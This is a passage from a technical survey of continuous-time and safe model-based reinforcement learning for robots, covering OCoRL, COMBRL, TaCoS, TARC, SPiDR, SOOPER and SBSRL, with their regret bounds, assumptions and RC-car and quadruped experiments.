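These bounds are for Gaussian processes. $\gamma_N$ is the most information that $N$ measurements could provide about the dynamics. For the common squared-exponential kernel, both $\gamma_N$ and $\beta_N$ grow only like powers of $\log N$, so all three bounds are sublinear. The adaptive strategy matches the oracle's rate, and the number of measurements it takes per episode grows very slowly. Its count in the table leaves out the measurement at the start of each interval, so the robot measures twice as often as the table shows.

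### What the bounds assume

The dynamics, cost and policy must be *Lipschitz continuous*, meaning their outputs change at most in proportion to changes in their inputs. Friction that switches abruptly between sticking and slipping violates this condition. The true dynamics must also stay inside the plausible band at every state and action in every episode. With Gaussian processes, this holds with high probability if the dynamics are smooth enough and the user knows a bound on the dynamics' complexity. Treven and colleagues describe accurate uncertainty estimates as an open research problem for Bayesian neural networks, the kind of model used on the car.

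The analysis also assumes that the planner finds the exact optimum and that the robot can measure $\dot{\mathbf{x}}$, the rate of change of the state, with some noise. Most sensors measure the state itself, and estimating its rate of change from two readings close together in time amplifies their errors. If two positions are measured 33 milliseconds apart, an error of 1 millimetre in one of them changes the estimated speed by 3 centimetres per second.

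All three bounds also contain the factor $e^{L_f(1+L_\pi)T}$, where $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ are the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics and the policy. This factor arises because small errors in a predicted path can grow exponentially with time. If $L_f(1+L_\pi)$ is 1 per second, the factor is about 20 for a 3-second episode and 22,000 for a 10-second one. The theorem shows that learning converges eventually, but because of this factor it gives no useful estimate of performance after 20 episodes.

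### Nine simulated systems

Treven and colleagues tested OCoRL on nine simulated systems, with 20 to 40 episodes each. Every episode had 10 measurements, or 20 for a quadrotor flying in three dimensions. The adaptive strategy in these tests predicted the whole path and chose all the measurement times at once, so that together they covered the path's uncertain parts, whereas the strategy in the proof worked through short intervals. The team tried two rules for choosing the times.

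The table gives the final costs for five of the systems; lower is better. The "best possible" and "discrete control" columns come from controllers that know the true dynamics.

| System | Best possible | Discrete control | OCoRL, better adaptive rule | OCoRL, equidistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer treatment | 20.57 | 21.05 | 20.68 | 21.05 |
| Cart pole | 17.49 | 19.96 | 17.52 | 17.63 |
| Bicycle model | 9.45 | 10.24 | 9.53 | 9.67 |
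| Furuta pendulum | 23.31 | 25.11 | 23.52 | 314.77 |
| Quadrotor, 3D | 7.38 | 7.84 | 7.51 | 9.41 |

With adaptive measurements, OCoRL beat discrete control on all nine systems, even though it had to learn the dynamics. However, the discrete controller was severely handicapped because it held each action for a whole measurement interval, which is 1.1 seconds on the cart pole (10 seconds divided by 9), while OCoRL could change its action continuously. Part of OCoRL's advantage therefore comes from finer control, and the gap would probably shrink if the discrete controller could act 30 times a second, as the RC car does.

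The comparison between adaptive and equidistant measurements is fairer, since both versions of OCoRL had the same control and the same number of measurements. The difference was small on most systems but large on the Furuta pendulum, where the equidistant result has a spread of ±411.01. That is larger than its mean, so a few runs probably failed badly. On an ordinary pendulum, equidistant measurements often recorded nearly the same state and action, while the adaptive ones were more varied. Treven and colleagues count equidistant sampling as better than discrete control on seven of the nine systems, but their figures show a tie on one of those seven, cancer treatment, which leaves six.

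The researchers tested the effect of optimism separately only on the pendulum, where it reduced the cost faster than planning with the mean model, whichever measurement strategy they used. They ran none of the OCoRL experiments on hardware and left systems with delays, such as the real car, to future work.

### A bonus instead of a search

OCoRL's imaginary inputs make planning expensive when the state has many dimensions. Iten, Treven and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient and Scalable Exploration in Continuous-Time RL*, replaced them with a reward for visiting uncertain states. Their algorithm, COMBRL, chooses the policy

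$$\pi_n=\arg\max_\pi\int_0^T\frac{r(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{u})+\lambda_n\|\boldsymbol\sigma_{n-1}(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{u})\|}{1+\lambda_n}\,dt.$$

The planner needs only one plausible model to predict the path, and in practice the mean model works well. The information term in the objective is the continuous-time counterpart of the bonus that SOMBRL added to the parking task. Dividing by $1+\lambda_n$ keeps the objective finite as $\lambda_n$ grows, without changing which policy is best. The robot optimizes only for reward at $\lambda_n=0$ and only for information as $\lambda_n\to\infty$.

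COMBRL's planning is simpler than OCoRL's, but its guarantee is weaker. Under similar assumptions, COMBRL's regret grows at most like $\sqrt{\gamma_N^3N}$. OCoRL's bound grows like $\sqrt{\gamma_N^2N}$, because $\beta_N$ is roughly $\sqrt{\gamma_N}$. The difference is minor for very smooth dynamics, where $\gamma_N$ grows slowly. For rougher dynamics, $\gamma_N$ can grow like a power of $N$, and COMBRL's bound is then sublinear only if the exponent is below one third, compared with one half for OCoRL.

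Iten and colleagues also proved that, for exploration without any reward, the uncertainty remaining along the path of even the least-explored policy shrinks at least as fast as $\sqrt{\gamma_N^3/N}$. Both results still require more measurements per episode as learning goes on. The regret proof also uses a $\lambda_n$ that grows exponentially with episode length, whereas the experiments used values tuned by hand or by an automatic rule. The hand-tuned value for the pendulum was 1.

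With Gaussian processes and five random seeds, COMBRL matched or exceeded OCoRL's performance on a pendulum and on an underpowered car that must rock back and forth to climb a hill. It needed 10.8 minutes of training on the pendulum, compared with OCoRL's 30.6, and 1.29 hours per episode on the hill, compared with 4.55. Planning with the mean model and no bonus took 10.4 minutes on the pendulum, so COMBRL's bonus adds little computation.

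The team then used ensembles of five neural networks on larger standard benchmarks, including a simulated humanoid. They compared COMBRL with the mean planner and with PETS, an earlier method by Chua and colleagues that samples predicted paths from an ensemble but has no bonus. COMBRL's advantage was largest on tasks with sparse rewards or weak motors.

Iten and colleagues also trained models on one task and then used them to plan for a different one, such as running backwards after learning to run forwards. Exploration without reward gave the best results on the new task in all seven cases, while the balanced version generally did better on the original task. A very large $\lambda_n$ harmed performance on the original task because the robot spent too much time exploring.

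These experiments, all simulated, took measurements at equal intervals and applied control at a fixed rate, so they test the uncertainty bonus but not the choice of measurement times. The hardware evidence for such a bonus still comes from SOMBRL's parking experiment, which used fixed time steps.

### Choosing how long to hold an action

OCoRL assumes that the robot can change its action continuously and chooses only when to measure. In *When to Sense and Control?*, Treven, Sukhija and colleagues (2024) combined the decisions of when to measure and when to change the action in a framework called TaCoS (time-adaptive control and sensing). At each interaction, the robot measures the state, and the policy then chooses an action and how long to hold it. The robot neither measures nor changes its action until that time is up.

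Without some limit, the policy would usually interact as often as possible. TaCoS therefore either charges a cost $c$ for each interaction or allows only $K$ of them. In the version with a cost, the reward for holding action $\mathbf{u}$ for a time $\tau$ is

$$\int_0^\tau b(\mathbf{x}(t),\mathbf{u})\,dt-c,$$

where $b$ is the task reward at each instant. The policy also receives the remaining time as an input. This turns the problem into an ordinary one with discrete decisions of varying length, which any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can solve.

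On a simulated pendulum, a cost of 0.1 reduced the number of interactions from 200 to 24. The policy applied full torque for long stretches during the swing and made short corrections at the top. It still solved the task with a limit of $K=5$. TaCoS also performed better than standard SAC when the minimum hold time was very short. SAC's performance fell sharply at high control rates, even with more time on the system and more computation.

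Treven and colleagues added OTaCoS, a model-based version that uses optimism. In the setting with interaction costs, its regret bound does not grow exponentially with episode length. This improvement comes from assuming Gaussian noise in the next state, so that a small prediction error only slightly changes the distribution of what happens next. But the bound is inversely proportional to the noise, which makes it useless for a nearly noiseless system. With a fixed number of interactions, the bound again has an exponential term, which grows with both $T$ and $K$.

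All the TaCoS experiments, including those with an RC car, were simulated. SAC needed about 6,000 episodes on the pendulum and 2,000 on the car, and OTaCoS needed fewer. Iten and colleagues later compared OTaCoS with a time-adaptive COMBRL, which did as well or better over 20 episodes on the pendulum and 70 on the simulated car.

Variable hold times have also been tested on hardware. In *TARC*, Arnav Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2025) trained policies in simulation with domain randomization and ran them without further training on the RC car and on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. Their method holds each action for a whole number of fixed time steps and learns no dynamics model, so the experiments test the timing of control but not optimism or the choice of measurements for learning.

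On the Go1, the computer evaluated the policy 365 times per 1,000 steps, and the robot performed better than with a policy that acted at every step. The policy ran at 16.7 Hz while the robot stood still and at 50 Hz when someone pushed it. In simulation, a fixed rate of 20 Hz gave a similar average reward, but results varied much more between training runs.

The car earned about the same reward as it did when controlled at every step, and its throttle commands changed by 21% less in total. In simulation, a fixed low rate did as well on this task, so adaptive timing probably doesn't explain the result.

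The car result is also relevant to the case for a simulator prior, because the policies learned the same 180° parking turn as in the SIM-FSVGD experiments without real driving data. They trained in the detailed simulator, which models tyre forces, with randomized mass, grip and motor strength. Domain randomization may therefore work better for this car than Rothfuss and colleagues suggested. However, Arnav Sukhija and colleagues report rewards rather than distances from the target, and did not compare their policies with SIM-FSVGD.

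Holding an action is also risky because the policy cannot respond to a disturbance until the hold ends, which can take a fifth of a second on the Go1 with the longest setting tested. TARC has no explicit safety constraint, so the policy learns to check more often in dangerous states only if the reward penalizes those states.

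## Can a robot trained from an imperfect simulator stay safe on real hardware?

The parking experiments put no limit on the damage the car could do while it learned. Subtracting points from the reward for each collision is not enough, because a policy may still cause collisions if the reward for the task outweighs the penalty. Krause's and Coros's groups have therefore developed methods that set a safety limit separate from the reward. Their RC car and a Unitree Go1 stayed within that limit on hardware, but the proofs behind the methods rely on assumptions that the real experiments did not fully satisfy.

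### What counts as safe

At every step the robot receives a reward and, separately, a safety cost $c$. The policy $\pi$ must earn as much reward as possible while satisfying

$$C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d.$$

Here $d$ is the *cost budget*, the upper limit on the expected accumulated cost, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later costs less weight. Because the limit applies to the average over many runs, a robot can meet the budget and still collide with something. For example, a policy that causes no cost in nine runs and a cost of 50 in the tenth averages 5, which satisfies a budget of 10.

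What the robot avoids also depends on how the researchers define the cost. The car has to reach a goal behind three tyres, and its cost at each step is

$$c_t=\sum_{i=1}^{3}\mathbf{1}\big[\|x_t-p_i\|<\rho_i\big]\,E_t+\mathbf{1}\big[x_t\notin\mathcal{V}\big],$$

where $x_t$ is the car's position, $p_i$ and $\rho_i$ are the centre and radius of tyre $i$, $E_t$ is the car's kinetic energy and $\mathcal{V}$ is the permitted area. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so hitting a tyre twice as fast costs four times as much, and a gentle touch costs very little.

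The Go1 incurs a cost of 1 at every step in which any joint has moved beyond 75% of its limit. A fall by itself adds no cost. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses this cost because excessive joint motion can make the legs hit each other, and because the robot measures its joint angles reliably.

The group had previously worked on safely tuning a few controller parameters. In *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2023) tuned a quadrotor by testing only settings that were safe with high probability under a Gaussian process model. Widmer, Kang and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to a quadruped's walking controller in *Tuning Legged Locomotion Controllers via Safe Bayesian Optimization*. This kind of search becomes impractical for a neural-network policy with thousands of parameters.

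### Penalizing disagreement between simulators

SPiDR trains the policy entirely in simulation. It starts from domain randomization, which can include a cost budget by requiring the average cost across the random simulators to stay below $d$. A small example from As and colleagues shows how this can fail. A robot chooses between a bold and a cautious action, and either one may lead to a state that brings both reward and cost. Suppose the bold action leads there 55% of the time in every simulator and 60% in reality, while the cautious one leads there 50% of the time in simulation and 55% in reality. If the budget allows 55%, domain randomization picks the bold action, which then exceeds the budget on the real robot. This can happen however small the simulators' error is.

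The team proved a bound on how far the real cost can exceed the simulated one:

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi)\le \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[C_{\xi}(\pi)\big]+\frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[D_W(p_\xi,p_{\text{real}})(s,a)\big].$$

The first term is the average cost across simulators with random parameters $\xi$. In the second, $D_W$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the simulated distribution of the next state is from the real one. $L_C$ limits how quickly the expected future cost can change from one state to another. With $\gamma=0.99$, the factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is 99, so even small errors in the dynamics can matter. If the right-hand side is below $d$, the real cost is also below $d$.

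Nobody can compute $D_W$ without data from the real robot. SPiDR replaces it with the disagreement among $n$ simulators that start from the same state and action. If simulator $i$ predicts the next state $s'_i$, with components $s'_{i,j}$, the cost used in training is

$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\sum_j \mathrm{Var}\big(s'_{1,j},\dots,s'_{n,j}\big).$$

The penalty makes the policy avoid actions whose outcome depends heavily on the uncertain parameters. For a pole on a cart, the disagreement was highest when the pole was nearly upright, where a small difference decides which way it falls. On the Go1, it rose sharply when the robot stumbled or flipped over. In the three simulated tasks where the team varied the number of simulators, eight were enough to stay within the budget, and using up to 32 added little training time.

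A simpler precaution is to train with a smaller budget than the real one. The team tried budgets of 7.5 and 0 for the car, which reduced the cost on the real car but not enough to meet the limit. With a budget of 0, the training algorithm could not find a policy that satisfied the constraint. A smaller budget also requires the same extra caution in every state, including those that the simulators predict well.

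### SPiDR on the car and the Go1

For the hardware tests, the team trained policies with five random seeds and ran each one five times on the car or ten times on the Go1. The Go1 had to follow commands for its forward, sideways and turning speeds. SPiDR met the budget on both robots. Plain domain randomization met it in simulation but far exceeded it on both real robots. The Go1 result was the same with a different reinforcement learning algorithm.

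SPiDR's extra caution did little to reduce performance. On the Go1, SPiDR and domain randomization lost about the same amount of reward when moved from simulation to the real robot. On the car, SPiDR earned more reward than domain randomization because it drove more slowly and did not overshoot the goal.

A rival method, RAMU, followed the commands in 12 ± 4.8% of the Go1 trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial without falling. As and colleagues think RAMU failed mainly because it trains in a single simulator, without domain randomization. They also ran it with its default settings. Comparing SPiDR with plain domain randomization is more informative, because the two methods differ only in the penalty.

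SPiDR's policies were trained without real data, but the team used the real robots to choose the penalty weight $\lambda$. In simulation, they found a range of values that made the penalty about as large as the cost. On the robot, they started with the largest of these values and lowered it until the real cost was close to the budget. On the car, the lowest non-zero value they tried, 45, met the budget and still performed well. As and colleagues report that when the initial value was large enough, the first deployment was already safe and later trials only improved performance. However, simulation alone is not enough to determine how large the initial value must be.

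### When all the simulators are wrong in the same way

Disagreement between the simulators measures how much a prediction depends on the random parameters, not how wrong it is. If every simulator leaves out the same effect, their predictions can agree and still be wrong, and the penalty will be too small.

The proof rules this out by assumption. The real dynamics must differ from the average simulator by at most a fixed amount $\varepsilon$, and so must each individual simulator. The predictions must also vary by at least some minimum amount everywhere. Under these conditions, and if the set of possible states is bounded, As and colleagues show that with high probability

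$$D_{\max}\le a\,v+b\,\varepsilon+r_n.$$

Here $D_{\max}$ is the Wasserstein distance between reality and the worst of the simulators, $v$ is the disagreement, $a$ and $b$ are constants of the problem, and $r_n$ is a sampling error that shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt{n}$. Adding simulators reduces $r_n$ but not $b\,\varepsilon$, the part due to the simulators' mismatch with reality. The weight $\lambda$ must be large enough to cover that part as well, but if it is too large, there may be no policy that meets the budget.

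The proof also requires the expected future cost to change gradually from state to state. The car's cost violates this, because it jumps from zero to the full kinetic energy at the edge of a tyre.

One simulated experiment tested policies for the car when all the training simulators shared an error. The team trained the policies on bicycle models without tyre forces, then tested them on a model with tyre forces and a more detailed motor. Domain randomization exceeded the budget even when the team widened the range of the throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9. SPiDR was the only method that stayed within the budget. Its penalty helped even with physics missing from every training simulator, probably because fast driving increases both the simulators' disagreement about the throttle and the effect of the missing tyre forces. Other robots may not have this overlap.

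### Learning on the robot with a policy to fall back on

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) introduced SOOPER, which keeps learning on the robot, whereas a SPiDR policy stays fixed after training. SOOPER needs a *prior policy*, a cautious policy trained beforehand that the robot can switch to when a new action looks unsafe. SPiDR is one way to produce it. The simulator prior in SIM-FSVGD is a distribution over dynamics functions rather than a policy.

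The robot also learns a dynamics model with an estimate of its epistemic uncertainty $\sigma$. Before each action of the new policy, the algorithm estimates the cost of taking that action and then following the prior policy for the rest of the run. The estimate, $Q$, is pessimistic because it adds a penalty proportional to $\sigma$ at every step. The robot takes the action only if

$$c_{<t}+\gamma^t Q(s_t,a_t)<d,$$

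where $c_{<t}$ is the discounted cost so far. Otherwise, it follows the prior policy.

For example, suppose the budget is 10, the cost so far is 4 and $\gamma^t$ is 0.8. A pessimistic future cost of 8 becomes 6.4 after discounting, so the total is 10.4, which triggers the switch. The robot gains more freedom as its model improves. Suppose 3 of those 8 units were the penalty for uncertainty, and more data has removed it. The remaining 5 become 4 after discounting, so the total is 8 and the robot can continue with the new policy.

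The rule works because an action passes the check only if the prior policy could take over right after it and still finish within the budget. Wendl and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, this keeps every episode within the budget with high probability.

The new policy trains on runs predicted by the learned model, where collisions do no harm. Each simulated run ends when the real robot would switch to the prior policy. The new policy then receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the prior policy would earn from there. If this estimate is 5 and a slightly wider route around a tyre would pass the check and earn 8, the new policy learns to take the wider route. If no permitted route earns more than 5, training does not discourage the switch.

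Without this ending, the policy would collect simulated reward for shortcuts that the real robot is never allowed to complete, and it would get no signal that the prior policy keeps taking over. In simulations of a car and of a cart with a pole, the costs fell with these endings and the robot relied on the prior policy less and less, but the costs stayed high when Wendl and colleagues removed them.

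Like SOMBRL, SOOPER adds a bonus for uncertainty to the reward. In SOOPER, this bonus can also enlarge the set of permitted policies, because data about a doubtful action may show that it is safe. The regret over $N$ episodes grows at most like $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}$, where $\Gamma$ is the most information that about $N\log N$ measurements could provide. If $\Gamma$ grows like a power of $N$, this bound is sublinear only if the exponent is below one seventh, compared with one third for COMBRL.

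### Driving around three tyres

In the hardware test, the team ran the RC car at 60 Hz on the course with three tyres. The prior policy came from a simulator, and the team repeated the experiment with five random seeds. By the end of training, the car earned roughly twice the prior policy's reward, having met the cost constraint throughout. In a second test, the team trained the prior policy on 25,000 real transitions, about 7 minutes of driving. The car again improved while meeting the constraint.

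These results are averages over the five seeds, which matches how the budget is defined, but an average can hide a single bad run. The team also ran no competing method on the car, so the test does not show how much damage ordinary learning would have caused. In simulation, SOOPER stayed within the budget on all five tasks and performed at least as well as any competing method that also did.

The prior policy helps with learning as well as safety. In one simulated navigation task, the team halved the size of the goal and used a policy trained on the larger goal as the prior. SOOPER learned the harder task, while versions that trained the new policy from scratch did not within 200 episodes. Replacing the prior policy with a hand-written rule that only brakes also kept the robot safe, but the robot learned more slowly.

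### What the proof assumes and what the car used

The safety proof requires a prior policy that stays within the budget under every dynamics function the robot initially considers plausible. From any state, the prior policy's expected cost must also be no higher than that of the best policy that stays within the budget. This second condition is hard to meet because the new policy may drive the car towards a tyre at a speed the prior policy would never have chosen, and the prior policy must still be able to recover.

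The uncertainty must also be *calibrated*, meaning that the true dynamics never leave the model's uncertainty band. OCoRL's proof needed the same condition, and both proofs derive it from assumptions about how smooth and complex the dynamics are.

The real car used an ensemble of neural networks instead, and the spread of their predictions served as the uncertainty estimate. Networks trained on the same data can make the same error, as simulators can, and the check may then allow an action it should block. Wendl and colleagues found the ensemble's uncertainty estimates reliable in practice. In simulation, SOOPER also stayed within the budget when they added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to actions that range from −1 to 1. These tests are encouraging, but the theorem does not guarantee safety for the system that drove the car.

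### Requiring safety in every sampled model

A paper from May 2026 drops both the uncertainty penalty and the switch to a prior policy. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, are all at ETH, and they include Krause and three other authors of the SOOPER paper. Their algorithm, SBSRL, draws $M$ plausible models $f_1,\dots,f_M$ and considers only policies that satisfy

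$$C(\pi,f_m)\le d-\Delta\quad\text{for every } m,$$

where $\Delta$ is a safety margin for the difference between the real dynamics and the closest sample. Suppose the expected costs under five models are 2, 3, 2, 4 and 30, and the budget is 10. The average is only 8.2, but the algorithm rejects the policy because of the fifth model.

SBSRL also turns exploration into a constraint by requiring the planned path to pass through at least a threshold amount of uncertainty. The constraint has no effect if the most rewarding policy is already informative enough, and exploration ends when no safe policy can reach the threshold. The user has to choose this threshold instead of tuning the weight of an exploration bonus. When Vignola and colleagues set it too high on a simulated pendulum, exploration ended early and performance suffered.

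The safety proof relies on at least one sample being close to the real dynamics. With probability at least $1-\delta$, this holds if

$$M\ge\frac{\log\delta}{\log\!\big(1-e^{-d_x(B^2/2+\phi(\zeta))}\big)},$$

where $d_x$ is the number of state variables, $B$ limits how complex the error of the initial model can be, and $\phi(\zeta)$ grows as the required closeness $\zeta$ becomes stricter. The number of samples rises exponentially with $d_x$. If $B^2/2+\phi(\zeta)$ were just 3, a system with seven state variables, such as the car, would need about 4 billion samples for 95% confidence.

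The experiments used 30 samples with the Gaussian processes, and five neural networks on the car. Vignola and colleagues describe the bound as a conservative worst case and found that far fewer samples were enough in practice. They also state that the theorems do not apply to the neural-network version.

For the hardware test, they returned to the RC car at 60 Hz. They first trained the networks on 25,000 real transitions collected with a safe but mediocre policy, then let the car learn for 75 episodes with each of three random seeds. They set the budget at 15 to allow minor contact with the tyres. SBSRL improved on the initial policy's reward and stayed within the budget throughout.

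They also ran a version that applied the limit only to the average of the networks' cost estimates. It started from the same data and networks but had higher costs during training. This is direct hardware evidence, which the SOOPER test lacked, that accounting for the less favourable models made learning on the real car safer. It comes from only three seeds, though, and the team compared SBSRL with SOOPER only in simulation, where SBSRL earned more reward while staying within the budget.
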